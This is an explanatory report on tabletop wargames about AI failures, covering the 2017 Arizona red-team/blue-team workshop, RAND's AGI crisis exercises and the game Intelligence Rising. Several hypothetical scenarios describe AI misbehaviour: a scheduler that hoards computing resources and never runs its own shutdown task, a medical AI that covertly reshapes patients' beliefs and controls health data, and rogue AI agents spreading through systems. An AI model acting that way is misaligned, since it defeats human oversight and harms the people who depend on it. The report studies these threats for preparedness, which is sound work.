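# Tabletop Wargaming of AI Failures, from Stock-Market Manipulation to Global Conflict

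## What is a tabletop wargame, and why play one about AI?

In a tabletop wargame, people rehearse a crisis by taking assigned roles in an invented emergency, deciding what to do and dealing with the consequences. Armies have used the method for two centuries to train officers and test plans. Since a 2017 workshop at Arizona State University, researchers, think tanks and governments have also applied it to artificial intelligence, with scenarios ranging from stock-market manipulation to war.

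*A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, a participant's account on the forum LessWrong, describes one such game. A dozen people sat around a conference table. One played the President of the United States, another the President's chief of staff, and another the entire AI safety community. The player facing the President was about to play a rogue AI. The scenario followed *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems speed up the building of their own successors and become superhuman by the end of 2027.

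Other games resemble committee meetings. In the "Day After AGI" exercises at RAND, an American policy research institute, players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the President. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most or all intellectual tasks.) Guided by a simulated National Security Advisor, they work out what a new AI development means for the country, debate the options their staffs present and recommend a course to the President. Serving politicians play too. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a game at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in which members of Congress weighed responses to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure.

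### The working vocabulary

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which people in assigned roles respond to an invented crisis, usually over a few hours. In the basic version described in the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Exercise Descriptions*, the scenario stays constant and participants talk through how they would handle it. In a wargame, the players' decisions change what happens next, often against an opposing side. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* uses this as the test of a wargame, in which people must "make decisions and respond to the consequences of those decisions". Practitioners use the two names loosely, and RAND calls its own sessions both exercises and games.

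In games with opposing sides, the red team attacks or argues for the failure and the blue team defends. Play proceeds in turns, each representing a set period in the scenario. In *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk describe a traditional turn at the US Naval War College: players write orders, staff acting as their subordinate commanders carry them out, and experts decide who won each engagement. Their largest game involved more than 700 people for nine 20-hour days, while RAND's AI games can take two hours.

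An inject is new information that the organisers introduce during play, such as a leaked memo or a false report of an attack. Adjudication means deciding what follows from the players' moves. An expert can rule on it, the players can agree among themselves, or the organisers can use fixed rules, dice or a computer model. The glossary *Wargame Related Acronyms and Terms* gives an example of adjudication by chance. If each of ten aircraft has a 50% chance of being shot down, the adjudicator draws a random number for each shot. Five losses is the most common result, but some plays will turn out much better or worse.

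Afterwards the organisers write an after-action report, describing what the players did and what the organisers conclude from it. In American emergency management, these reports record strengths, areas for improvement and the corrective actions to take, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site.

### Red-teaming and simulation

The term "red team" causes the most confusion, because AI developers use it for a different activity. They red-team a model by attacking the software, for instance by trying to make it produce dangerous instructions or ignore its safeguards. A tabletop exercise about AI tests people and institutions, and can be run without any AI. Hicks, Guest and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks*, reported from a workshop of experts that the AI community uses the term loosely, and that the technique suits known risks better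 than unknown ones. Even careful writers conflate the two activities. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, list red-teaming and tabletop exercises as separate ways for states to reduce mistrust, but count them as a single item in their abstract.

A simulation runs a model forward in time, which a computer can do without players. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) says that a simulation may determine the outcomes in a wargame, but is not itself the wargame. NATO's handbook goes further and excludes any exercise in which an automated system makes the decisions. Language models, AI systems trained on text that can write and reason, have made it harder to separate simulations from wargames. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) presents Snow Globe, a program in which AI, humans or a mixture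 can carry out every stage of a text-based game, from preparing the scenario to analysing the results.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, call it a category error to treat games played only by models as wargames, because such games produce data about models and not about the people who would run a real crisis. They are right when the question is about human leaders. But the model's behaviour is the relevant evidence for how an AI adviser would behave under pressure, and Panda and Reddie accept that use.

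### Games that teach and games that answer a question

A teaching game gives its players experience of making decisions, while an analytic game gives its sponsor information about decisions. Most games do some of both, but the UK handbook repeats the advice of Francis McHugh, who wrote the Naval War College's manual in the 1960s, to choose one as the main objective.

Whether a game is meant for teaching or analysis affects what anyone can conclude from it. The organiser of a teaching game may reasonably steer it, by making sure the crisis gets bad enough for the lesson to sink in. The game has worked if players leave with a better grasp of the problem. An analytic game needs a research question, a plan for recording what players decide and why, and an organiser who will let them make dull decisions. An after-action report from a steered game can read just like a set of findings, so it helps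 to know whether an AI exercise was meant for teaching, analysis or, as is often the case, both.

### From the Prussian army to RAND

Modern wargaming began in Prussia in the 1820s, when an officer named von Reiswitz and his son wrote rules for representing tactical manoeuvres, called *Kriegsspiel*. The chief of the general staff saw a demonstration in 1824 and introduced it to the army. Other countries copied it. Between the world wars, the US Navy played out a war with Japan so often at its war college that Admiral Nimitz said there in 1950 that nothing in the real war had been a surprise except the kamikaze attacks. He was complimenting his hosts after a victory, so his remark is limited evidence of how well the games anticipated the war. The kamikaze exception comes up again below.

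Nuclear weapons made political decisions the most important ones, and such games did not address them. In the mid-1950s two divisions of RAND, which then worked for the US Air Force, built rival games to study these decisions, and both named theirs the Cold War Game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) reconstructs both games from RAND's archives.

The mathematicians wanted a device for testing strategies. Their players jointly managed nineteen countries with five-commodity economies, and a table fixed the damage from a hydrogen bomb. If an undamaged country struck another undamaged country, the target lost 50% of its capital and 30% of its population. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, wanted judgement to go into the rules and stay out of the play, with the player acting as "something like an analogue computer". In one game, the American and Soviet sides opened with hydrogen bombs,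 and the third player, who controlled an invented Middle East, then occupied them both.

RAND's social scientists thought the design ridiculous. They played their own version four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Area specialists acted as governments and could try anything the referees did not rule unreasonable. They submitted their moves secretly to the referees, who could leak them to the other side, sometimes in garbled form. A committee called "Nature" introduced events outside any government's control, such as a famine or the death of an important person. Organisers today would call these injects. Three senior diplomats joined the fourth game, which took nearly all the working time of its 13 team members for a month. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of the four games. One participant recalled "a sense of crushing responsibility", and noted that people who had called for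 bold policies in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised.

*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the difference to realism, which engaged the players' emotions and so their moral intuitions. That may well be right, but the two games also had different players and differed in how much each side could see of the other's position, and they were played only a handful of times. It is safer to say that two games about the same conflict, from the same institute and within about two years of each other, had opposite outcomes.

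The social scientists' design was the one that spread, to the State Department, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere. By the early 1960s American officials were playing out crises over Berlin with red, blue and control teams. RAND analysts also gamed three separate European crises in which players could go as far as general war, and Averch and Lavin (1964), in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, considered how escalation in games compares with escalation in real crises. Doubts about the method circulated inside RAND from early on. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) recounts a 1964 exchange of drafts on its strengths and weaknesses, which one of the three participants thought still relevant enough to republish in 1991. In *A focus on gaming for research*, RAND traces the idea of the Washington–Moscow hotline to a 1961 game.

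### Schelling's argument

Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist who later won a Nobel prize, also took part in the 1964 exchange. He gave the best-known defence of the method in a 1987 essay, quoted at length in *Thomas Schelling: a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020). Schelling grants that games motivate people and let officials try out policies they would not want to be responsible for proposing, but he says ordinary analysis could in principle reach the same insights. He sets games apart for one reason, which is that even the most rigorous analyst cannot draw up "a list of the things that would never occur to him".

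Someone planning alone against an adversary can list what the adversary might do and prepare an answer to each move. More work makes the list longer, but it will never include a move the planner does not think of. An opponent knows different things and has a reason to look for moves the plan does not cover. Those moves also come after the planner has committed forces or made a public promise, when it is too late to go back and revise. Another player can also misread the planner's messages, which the planner cannot do alone because they always know what the messages were supposed to mean.

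The argument shows only that a second mind is useful, and a hostile colleague reading the draft would provide some of that benefit without a game. Even a whole table of players will miss some things, as the Navy failed to anticipate the kamikaze attacks. Games about AI have a further limit, because the person playing a rogue AI can only make moves that occur to a human, whereas RAND could have a specialist on the Soviet Union play the Soviet side.

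Still, there are few alternatives to wargames. Panda and Reddie point out that strategists took to gaming because they have no nuclear war between states to observe, and people planning for advanced AI are in much the same position. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025), on a game about relations between states as AGI arrives, gives a similar reason: AGI is uncertain but technically credible, and national leaders would have to make decisions about it amid economic, military and cultural strains.

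### Four kinds of claim

A game about an AI failure might support a claim that the failure is possible, or claims about how it would unfold, where the response would break down, or how likely the failure is. These claims need quite different evidence.

Showing that a failure is possible takes the least evidence. If a player thinks of a failure nobody had considered, and the experts present cannot say why it would not work, one play is enough to justify a closer look. But much of any scenario is assumption. In the games behind RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on "societal warfare", China exploits American anger about AI and lost jobs, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. The organisers wrote that campaign into the scenario, so the games cannot be evidence that China could carry it out. Only what the players add can count as evidence, and any technical claims they make still have to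 be tested outside the game.

It is harder to learn from a game how a crisis would unfold, because the adjudicator influences every step. The Berlin games are a good example. In GBH's *Interview with Thomas Schelling, 1986*, Schelling recalled that the first game he joined was meant to study the headquarters of the American nuclear bomber force, because the organisers expected the war to go nuclear so fast that the important decisions would be made there. After many games, nothing much had ever happened at the headquarters. The control team planted misinformation to provoke the two sides, but it rarely worked. This result deserves some weight because the organisers neither expected nor wanted it, but it only describes how Western officials of the 1960s behaved when playing both themselves and the Soviets.

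Games seem best suited to showing where a response would break down, since players bring real procedures with them and the weak point is often something one can check afterwards. In 1905 Major General Grierson ran a five-month game of a German attack on France. The Admiralty had planned to ship the British army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game only 22 were in operation by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34. Anyone could then go and count ships. (The UK handbook also credits the game with the Entente Cordiale, which Britain and France had signed the year before.)

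Schelling described a subtler breakdown to GBH. Four NATO allies gamed a new agreement that fixed in advance what they would do at each of three stages of a crisis. After two and a half days, they concluded that the agreement had mainly shifted their argument from what to do next to which stage they were in. A playbook for an AI emergency, which settles beforehand who does what, could have the same problem. Players in RAND's societal-warfare games had similar trouble with attribution, struggling to establish who was behind the attacks in time to respond.

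Wargames are least useful for estimating how likely something is. Players used nuclear weapons in two of 26 crisis games at MIT between 1958 and 1972. That is about 8%, but it doesn't estimate the chance of nuclear use in a real crisis, because the organisers chose both the crises and the players. NATO's handbook says wargames are neither reproducible nor predictive. Running more games would partly help. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* says most games described as analytic have not adequately measured statistical significance or run enough baselines for comparison. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report covers loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Its 26 games make up a large programme, yet they average only about five plays for each of five scenarios. But even a thousand plays would only show how often an outcome occurs once the invented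 crisis has begun. They would not show how often such a crisis would begin, because the scenario assumes that it does.

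## What did the 2017 Arizona workshop on bad AI outcomes do?

From 24 to 26 February 2017, AI researchers, security specialists and policy experts met at Arizona State University for a workshop called "Envisioning and Addressing Adverse AI Outcomes". They argued about six ways AI might go badly wrong, with a separate red team and blue team for each. The organisers were Eric Horvitz, who managed a research laboratory at Microsoft; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; and Lawrence Krauss, a theoretical physicist who directed the university's Origins Project, which hosted the workshop. According to the University of Michigan's *AI: What could possibly go wrong?* (2017), about 40 people attended, and Tallinn and Elon Musk funded the event.

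That figure fits the Origins Project's *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence Scientific Workshop — Participant List* (2017), which lists 29 participants and nine observers. Four of the participants worked at Microsoft Research. Some came from OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group), the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and NATO's cyber defence centre. Others came from institutes concerned with threats to human survival, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Musk contributed to the scenarios but could not attend, nor could the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David McAllester.

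The three organisers also scheduled a public debate, "Who's in Control?", for the Saturday evening. Krauss said in ASU Now's *Will we control artificial intelligence or will it control us?* (2017) that it was worth looking realistically at where AI might go, but that the aim was not to make people afraid of the future, since AI could be a great boon.

### Where the scenarios came from

Most of the ideas came from the participants, who sent in descriptions of outcomes that worried them. The organisers combined these with their own ideas, grouped them into six areas and chose one outcome in each. They explained this in an email four days before the workshop, *Adverse Outcomes & Teams for Origins Project Scientific Workshop* (Krauss, 2017), and acknowledged that some of the descriptions were more specific than others. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at Michigan, contributed the chosen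 scenario on stock-market manipulation, according to the University of Michigan's *Wellman participates in AI doomsday prevention workshop*.

The organisers collected the scenarios in a 20-page book, the Origins Project's *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which survives in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Epstein Library*, the government's release of its files on Jeffrey Epstein, to whom Krauss had forwarded the organisers' email. Epstein is not on the participant list. The six scenarios were these:

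- **Financial markets.** AI makes existing kinds of market manipulation faster, larger and harder to detect.
- **Information and democracy.** Personalised persuasion and convincing fakes leave citizens with no shared account of what is going on.
- **War.** Automated systems leave commanders too little time to check a false signal, and a large war starts.
- **Cyberattack.** Autonomous cyberweapons built by states spread to criminals, or act on a mistaken reading of their surroundings.
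- **Runaway resource use.** An AI system with a harmless task takes over more and more of a company's computers.
- **Gradual disempowerment.** People come to rely on AI advice so heavily that they no longer direct their own lives.

The market and war write-ups describe dangerous conditions but not a sequence of events. Other write-ups read more like stories, with steps that a critic can dispute one at a time.

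The runaway-resources scenario is the most precise of them. It starts from two ideas in the theory of AI risk. One is that a system can be very capable whatever its goal is. The other is that many goals are easier to reach with more resources, so a capable system may gather resources even if nobody asked it to. In the scenario, a technology company builds a system that learns by trial and error to assign computing tasks to machines. Its score depends on how quickly tasks finish, with urgent ones counting for more. Its own learning is one of the tasks it schedules.

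The scheduler does well in a test on a single cluster of dedicated machines, and the company puts it into service. A few months later it runs short of memory, so an engineer removes its fixed allotment and lets it use capacity elsewhere. Its decisions about where to run its own learning task now affect its score, and the resulting feedback loop leads it to launch more and more copies of that task at very high priority. In a further step, labeled a "stretch" in the book, the engineers order a shutdown, but the shutdown is itself a task that needs a machine, and the scheduler never assigns it one. Staff then have to switch off the servers by hand, including some in remote places.

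Until that last step, people do only what a competent engineer might do on an ordinary working day, and the system needs no superhuman ability. The shutdown failure is less plausible because it requires a company that has no quick way to stop the scheduler except through the scheduler itself. Even without that ending, the scenario raises the practical question of who should review a change like the engineer's.

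The disempowerment scenario takes more than three decades, and most of what happens in it is good. Technology companies sell an assistant that listens to medical consultations, checks them against the patient's records and advises the doctor. Patients are happier when it speaks aloud, as if it were a consultant in the room. It cuts costs, so insurers and the government promote it, and the healthcare companies that resist it fall behind their competitors. By 2030 the assistant also watches faces and body language, and the law requires that it have access to everyone's relevant data. When patients die because of its decisions, the courts rule that the benefits to humanity outweigh the risks to individuals. By 2040 it has begun to change patients' beliefs and behaviour to improve their health, and nobody is sure whether its makers designed it to do this. By 2050 AI systems descended from it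 govern how people live across much of the world, in ways no one can inspect, and most people are healthier and happier.

The book then adds that there seem to be fewer people with mental and physical disabilities than expected, and it is hard to find out why because the system controls the health data. The scenario is hard to defend against because the people in charge have good evidence at each stage for going further. It is also hard to attack in the usual sense, because there is no enemy and no single day on which things go wrong. The organisers asked instead how people could notice a harm that builds up this slowly.

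The information scenario follows a similar pattern, although its write-up also covers deliberate propaganda. Its sample trajectory begins with personalised advertising, which keeps making money while newspapers' online income and donations to sites such as Wikipedia stagnate or fall. More and more publishers let brokers customise their content in return for a share of the advertising revenue. Soon there are billions of versions, updated hourly, and nobody can check them all. Some of the political and pharmaceutical advertising seriously harms a minority of the people who see it, especially the less privileged.

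The book's contributors expected autonomous cyberweapons to start appearing in less than 15 years, because they thought cybersecurity would follow chess and Go, where computers were at first worse than people and then quickly overtook them. In August 2016, DARPA had held a contest between programs that find and repair software flaws by themselves, and the winner then came last in a tournament against human teams. The contributors also thought purely defensive systems could be dangerous, because they might mistake an administrator's routine maintenance for an attack and block it.

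### How the teams worked

The organisers chose a chair for each topic and assigned people to teams based on their interests and backgrounds. Each team had four or five members, and most participants served on two teams.

| Scenario | Chair | Red team | Blue team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial markets | Michael Wellman | Miles Brundage, Randy Bryant, Gary Marchant, Jaan Tallinn | Michael Littman, Greg Cooper, Yan Shoshitaishvili, Frank Wilczek |
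| Information and democracy | Shahar Avin | Miles Brundage, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Andrew Maynard, Eric Horvitz | Gary Marchant, Gireeja Ranade, Michael Littman, Subbarao Kambhampati, Jeremy Gillula |
| War | Bart Selman | Richard Mallah, Eric Horvitz, Michael Wellman, Frank Wilczek | Vinh Nguyen, Kathleen Fisher, Lawrence Krauss, John Launchbury, Rachel Bronson |
| Cyberattack | Kathleen Fisher | Jeffrey Coleman, John Launchbury, Vinh Nguyen, Mauno Pihelgas | Ashish Kapoor, Randy Bryant, Yan Shoshitaishvili, Ben Zorn |
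| Runaway resource use | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Jaan Tallinn, Nate Soares, Jeffrey Coleman, Bart Selman | Dario Amodei, Greg Cooper, Shahar Avin, Ben Zorn |
| Gradual disempowerment | Gireeja Ranade | Richard Mallah, Andrew Maynard, Nate Soares, Mauno Pihelgas, Jeremy Gillula | Subbarao Kambhampati, Lawrence Krauss, Dario Amodei, Frank Wilczek |

Six people attacked in one session and defended in another. Launchbury, of DARPA, and Nguyen, of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, defended in the war session and attacked in the cyberattack session. Others stayed on one side. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked in both of his sessions, and Amodei, then at OpenAI, defended in both of his. Avin and Cooper helped write the runaway-resources scenario and were then assigned to prevent it.

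The red team had to make the outcome more damaging, longer lasting or harder to deal with, which included finding arguments for why any attempt to disrupt it would fail. The blue team had to make the outcome less likely, or less damaging if it happened, and could propose technical designs, regulation, treaties or changes in working practice. The organisers also asked the blue team what evidence might warn people early enough to act.

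Each group had half an hour on the Friday to prepare. The sessions, on Saturday and Sunday morning, were scheduled to last 85 minutes each. The chair had 10 minutes to present the scenario, each team had 15 to comment, and the remaining 45 were for open discussion among everyone in the room.

The workshop resembled a debate with assigned sides, and its organisers called it an experiment. By the definitions given earlier, it was not a wargame, because the schedule had no turns or adjudicator. It was not quite a tabletop exercise either, because the participants spoke as themselves.

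The blue team spoke first, so its prepared remarks responded to the chair's overview rather than to the red team's attack. If the red team came up with the kind of unforeseen move that Schelling valued, the blue team could respond only in the open discussion, along with everyone else. The format also favoured the red team by letting it claim that a safeguard would fail without having to play out the attack.

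The choice of participants also limited the workshop. In the war session, the defenders included two American security officials, who could say something about how their own institutions work. Nobody on the participant list came from a bank, a stock exchange or a financial regulator. The market session's teams were therefore well placed to judge what an AI trading system might be able to do, but much less so to say how a regulator would respond.

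### What came out of it

The organisers do not appear to have published a final report. The public record consists of the scenario book and the organisers' other papers, a Bloomberg article, and short notes from participants and their institutions. The organisers wrote their papers before the sessions, so the papers show what each side was meant to argue but not how well it did.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin, Clark and colleagues, 2018) describes a different workshop in its appendix, on "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", which Brundage and Avin chaired in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017, less than a week before the Arizona one. This well-known publication is easy to mistake for the missing report because it covers some of the same dangers and four of the people who wrote it were in Arizona.

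The clearest account of the workshop's lessons comes from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which Tallinn co-founded and which sent Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh. CSER reported "numerous actionable take-home messages". Its two examples were that researchers should look further into several areas where AI safety and cybersecurity overlap, and that there was room for new kinds of regulation in fields such as automated finance and healthcare.

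Both lessons are sensible, but they are topics for further work more than findings. It is also hard to tell how much they came from the workshop. Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh had contributed to the cyberattack scenario, and Avin had come almost straight from the Oxford meeting on AI misuse. The market scenario listed monitoring and regulation among the remedies for its teams to consider, so the idea of regulation predated the discussion. The healthcare half of the second lesson is more likely to have been learned at the workshop, since the disempowerment write-up includes only a general question about what might be done, and the laws in its story consistently help the technology.

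According to the University of Michigan, the organisers wanted the workshop to start conversations about what needed to happen, raise awareness and combine ideas from different disciplines, as well as produce solutions.

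## How is such an exercise designed and run?

The participants in Arizona argued about bad outcomes, but none had to choose an action and deal with the result. To turn such a debate into an exercise, an organiser has to decide its purpose, when the crisis happens, who plays, what the players know and may do, who determines the consequences, how to represent the AI and what to record. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises and a game called Intelligence Rising differ on nearly all of these points.

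### The choices an organiser makes

Most of the other choices depend on the question. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) lists four purposes for policy games, following the researcher Elizabeth Bartels. Organisers can use a game to draw out how experts think a problem works, compare how people decide under different conditions, look for new options, or judge players' decisions against a standard. These purposes can conflict. To compare conditions, organisers have to keep everything else the same from one run to the next, but to find new options, they have to let players do unusual things.

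If the crisis is set next year, players can rely on the laws, agencies and power stations they already know. Setting it ten years ahead allows for a far more capable AI, but someone has to invent the world around it, and that person's assumptions then shape more of the result.

Officials know how their departments behave in an emergency, and AI researchers know what a system might be able to do, but few people know both, so organisers have to balance the two when choosing players. They also have to decide whether to give everyone the same briefing. Separate briefings and secret moves let players misread one another, which was part of Schelling's case for gaming, but they make the game harder to run.

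Players can choose their moves from a list or make up their own. A list makes runs easier to compare but rules out any move the organiser did not think of. Players' objectives also matter. War on the Rocks describes a nuclear crisis game with AI players in which the two sides avoided war until the organisers told one of them to settle the dispute on its own terms. That side then escalated to nuclear use. The organisers ran each version only a few times, so the finding is tentative, but it suggests that objectives should be chosen with care.

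Someone then has to adjudicate, and in a small exercise the facilitator usually does it alone. Larger games may have a separate group of adjudicators, called a white cell, partly so that players don't suspect the facilitator of pushing the story along. A player commenting on *thoughts on ai safety megagame design*, a game designer's post on LessWrong, complained that the game master only had time for quick, ad hoc rulings on people's creative strategies. The same player thought this game, which lasted an hour and a half, had taught them about as much as one they had played for more than six hours.

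An exercise can represent the AI in several ways. The organiser can write it into the scenario, in which case it does what the briefing says and cannot respond to anything the players try. A person can play it, as in the game based on *AI 2027*, or a language model can. It can also be a technology that the players own and improve.

Finally, the organiser needs a record of what players decided and why, because notes on decisions alone are not much use for analysis. The organiser should also know before play begins what the notetakers are listening for, although they may then miss other things.

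### RAND's two-hour crisis

RAND based the Day After exercises on the view that US policy on AGI is more likely to develop through crises than to be made mainly in advance. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that this is because AGI's effects are potentially so large, and so uncertain in their details. On this view, the useful preparation is contingency planning, so RAND asks three questions of every exercise: what the players had to decide and what information they wanted, what capabilities they wished they had, and which playbooks they thought someone should already have written.

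Ten to sixteen people take part, and they need no preparation. In the standard version they form the Principals Committee, with the facilitator as National Security Advisor. RAND asks for only light role-play, so players represent their department's interests but don't have to imitate anyone who has held the post. An expert briefs them on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis and answers their questions. The facilitator then takes them through their objectives, the prepared courses of action, and the possible consequences of each.

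In the second turn, the expert returns with more news, which is usually bad. Afterwards, the players say what they now think of their first round of advice. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to identify what could have prevented it or made it less damaging.

The Robot Insurgency scenario shows how the two turns fit together. In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are now spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories.

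Players learn this whatever they advised in the first turn, so the format is a tabletop exercise rather than a wargame. It is closer still to what Gruetzemacher and colleagues call a decision game, in which players respond to a prompt and explain their reasoning, and the organiser has fixed any consequences beforehand. Because every group faces the same second turn, RAND can compare their responses to it. But players never find out what their advice would have caused. A group that recommended a show of force against China would learn that China was not to blame, but not how China would have reacted.

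A fixed second turn also lets the organisers remove a solution that worked in the first. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, adapted the method for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 playing cabinet members in each session. In the first turn, criminals were exploiting an AI model whose developer the government had backed, so ministers had some influence over the company. In the second, an equally capable model with few safeguards appeared that anyone could download and run, and influence over the first model's developer no longer helped.

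RAND normally sets the crisis 12 to 18 months in the future and tells players to assume that technology, politics and known weaknesses are much as they are today, except where the scenario differs. The Robot Insurgency exercises, which began in spring 2025, were set slightly sooner, in late 2025 or early 2026. The short horizon lets officials draw on what they know about their own agencies, but because of it scenarios soon go out of date.

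Participants' government experience varied a good deal. The attendance figures Smith and colleagues give for the four Robot Insurgency sessions add up to 50 participants: seven current or former senior officials, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth session had worked in government, while nine of the 12 participants in the third were junior analysts. A finding that participants in all four sessions wanted something therefore combines the views of people who have sat in the kind of meeting being simulated with those of people who have mostly read about it. Agreement between such different groups is reassuring on general points, but the third session is weak evidence of how a real Principals Committee would behave.

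A dedicated notetaker listens for key issues, capabilities and playbooks, and records both what players ask for and what their discussion implies would be useful. RAND analysts who watched the sessions then review the notes and identify the issues that the players' decisions depended on.

Because RAND repeats each scenario, the analysts can report how often a point came up. Players in all four Robot Insurgency sessions wanted to cooperate with China against the rogue AI. Somebody pointed out in only one session that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks players would need for that. The second point is arguably more valuable, because once one person has thought of it, engineers can check it without playing the game again.

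RAND's method makes some findings very likely. Notetakers who listen for missing capabilities will find some, and players can ask for secure communications, for example, without giving up backup power systems to pay for them. The first turn of Robot Insurgency also leaves the attacker's identity open, so players predictably put attribution near the top of their list. Their view that the right responses to China, terrorists and a rogue AI were incompatible is more informative, because it explains why a wrong guess about the attacker would be hard to undo.

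Smith and colleagues plan to test some of these wishes. In future runs, players might start with the ability to analyse and attribute the attack quickly, or with a ready-made playbook to criticise. If players who can attribute the attack still get stuck, attribution was not the main problem. Such tests would provide better evidence than another list of wishes. They would also require keeping the runs more consistent, because RAND made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between the first four runs to sharpen the discussion.

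### How large the RAND programme is

RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the programme's web page, gives the total as "hundreds of immersive simulations". The last exact count is older, from autumn 2025, when Rich Girven, a member of the RAND team, reported 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. That is about 27 player hours a run, or 13 or 14 people playing for two hours, which fits the stated format.

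The published reports cover only part of how these exercises are designed and run. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which China starts a crash programme to build AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario about an AI-generated virus. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games from October 2025 to February 2026.

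RAND's two largest reports are *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*, mentioned earlier, and *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*. Each covers 26 games, and the second runs up to May 2026. Both draw on games of the Business and Civil Society scenario, so some games may appear in both, and adding the reports' totals would probably overstate the number of separate games.

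Few AI exercises are repeated this many times. Repetition makes a finding less likely to be the result of one forceful player or one bad session, but it does not remove the effects of features that all the runs share, such as the two-turn structure. Players also bring their own ideas of what AGI is. Predd and colleagues found that the advice in Two Moonshots depended on how much time people thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI.

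### Intelligence Rising

In July 2017, five months after he chaired the Arizona session on information and democracy, Shahar Avin tried out a much freer game, a role-play about AI strategy with no fixed structure. He ran it with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, two researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Avin developed it further with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, and by 2018 it was becoming Intelligence Rising, still as free play. The designers wrote the first full set of rules at a five-day workshop in Oxford in late summer 2019 and revised them at a second workshop in February 2020. They moved the game online when the pandemic arrived, and play in person resumed in 2022.

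The rules create four teams, two states and two technology companies, for example the United States, China, Google and Baidu. Each turn, a team decides how to divide its research effort and chooses two "policy actions", which can be almost anything its members can put into words. The limit of two is deliberate, so that a government occupied with a trade dispute and an election has no attention left for AI safety. All the teams commit to their choices before seeing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then works out the results together. A team can keep its research or its actions secret, in which case the facilitator resolves them in private.

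Each team has a budget and scores for soft, hard and cyber power. The facilitator uses these numbers to decide how an action turns out, and the outcome changes the numbers for later turns. Dice add chance, so a strong team's sensible plan can still fail. A good deal of the uncertainty comes from hidden information, because a team that cannot see its rival's research has to guess how far ahead or behind it is.

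The game arranges technology in a tree, in which teams need some advances before they can reach others. The online version simplified the tree to two lanes, one for AI that models language and the world and the other for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. At the fourth and highest level, basic research leads either to AGI, which in this game means a single system pursuing its own goals, or to a broad collection of AI services that together can do as much. The designers call both "radically transformative", meaning they would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

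The online version also gave each team its own conditions for winning and added conditions under which everybody loses. Products built from the research can cause "concerns", which are predefined harmful side effects that players can spend actions to reduce.

Much still depends on the facilitator, who must rule on free-form actions on the spot and tell the story that connects them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators differed, for example, in how they handled the nationalisation of a company and how they decided whether an advanced AI system was safe. The second difference is serious because the safety of the final system can determine whether everybody loses.

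The facilitators noticed that players were more engaged in person than online and came up with more creative actions, because teammates argued across a table. Keeping track of the game world was also easier, because online a facilitator had to follow several video calls and a stream of private messages.

### What the facilitators of 43 games observed

Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play. To draw lessons from the games, each separately listed what policymakers need to know, what kept happening in the games and how their own views had changed. Alexander Saeri, a colleague who had not run any games, then led a session in which they grouped their answers. Saeri had given them their own notes to refresh their memories, but they had filled in the game's record form for only 17 of the 43 games.

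The findings are therefore the considered recollections of three people who designed, ran and wrote up the game, as they acknowledge. They had also compared notes for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be. Players were recruited by word of mouth, and most already knew something about AI. Five of the games took place at Effective Altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common.

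The facilitators saw races between the teams as destabilising, and concluded that AI could badly disrupt society well before the most advanced systems arrive. But the designers built the game to resemble a race. Teams have separate winning conditions and put effort into research every turn, so racing is close to the default. A series of games in which players declined to race would have been more surprising and more informative.

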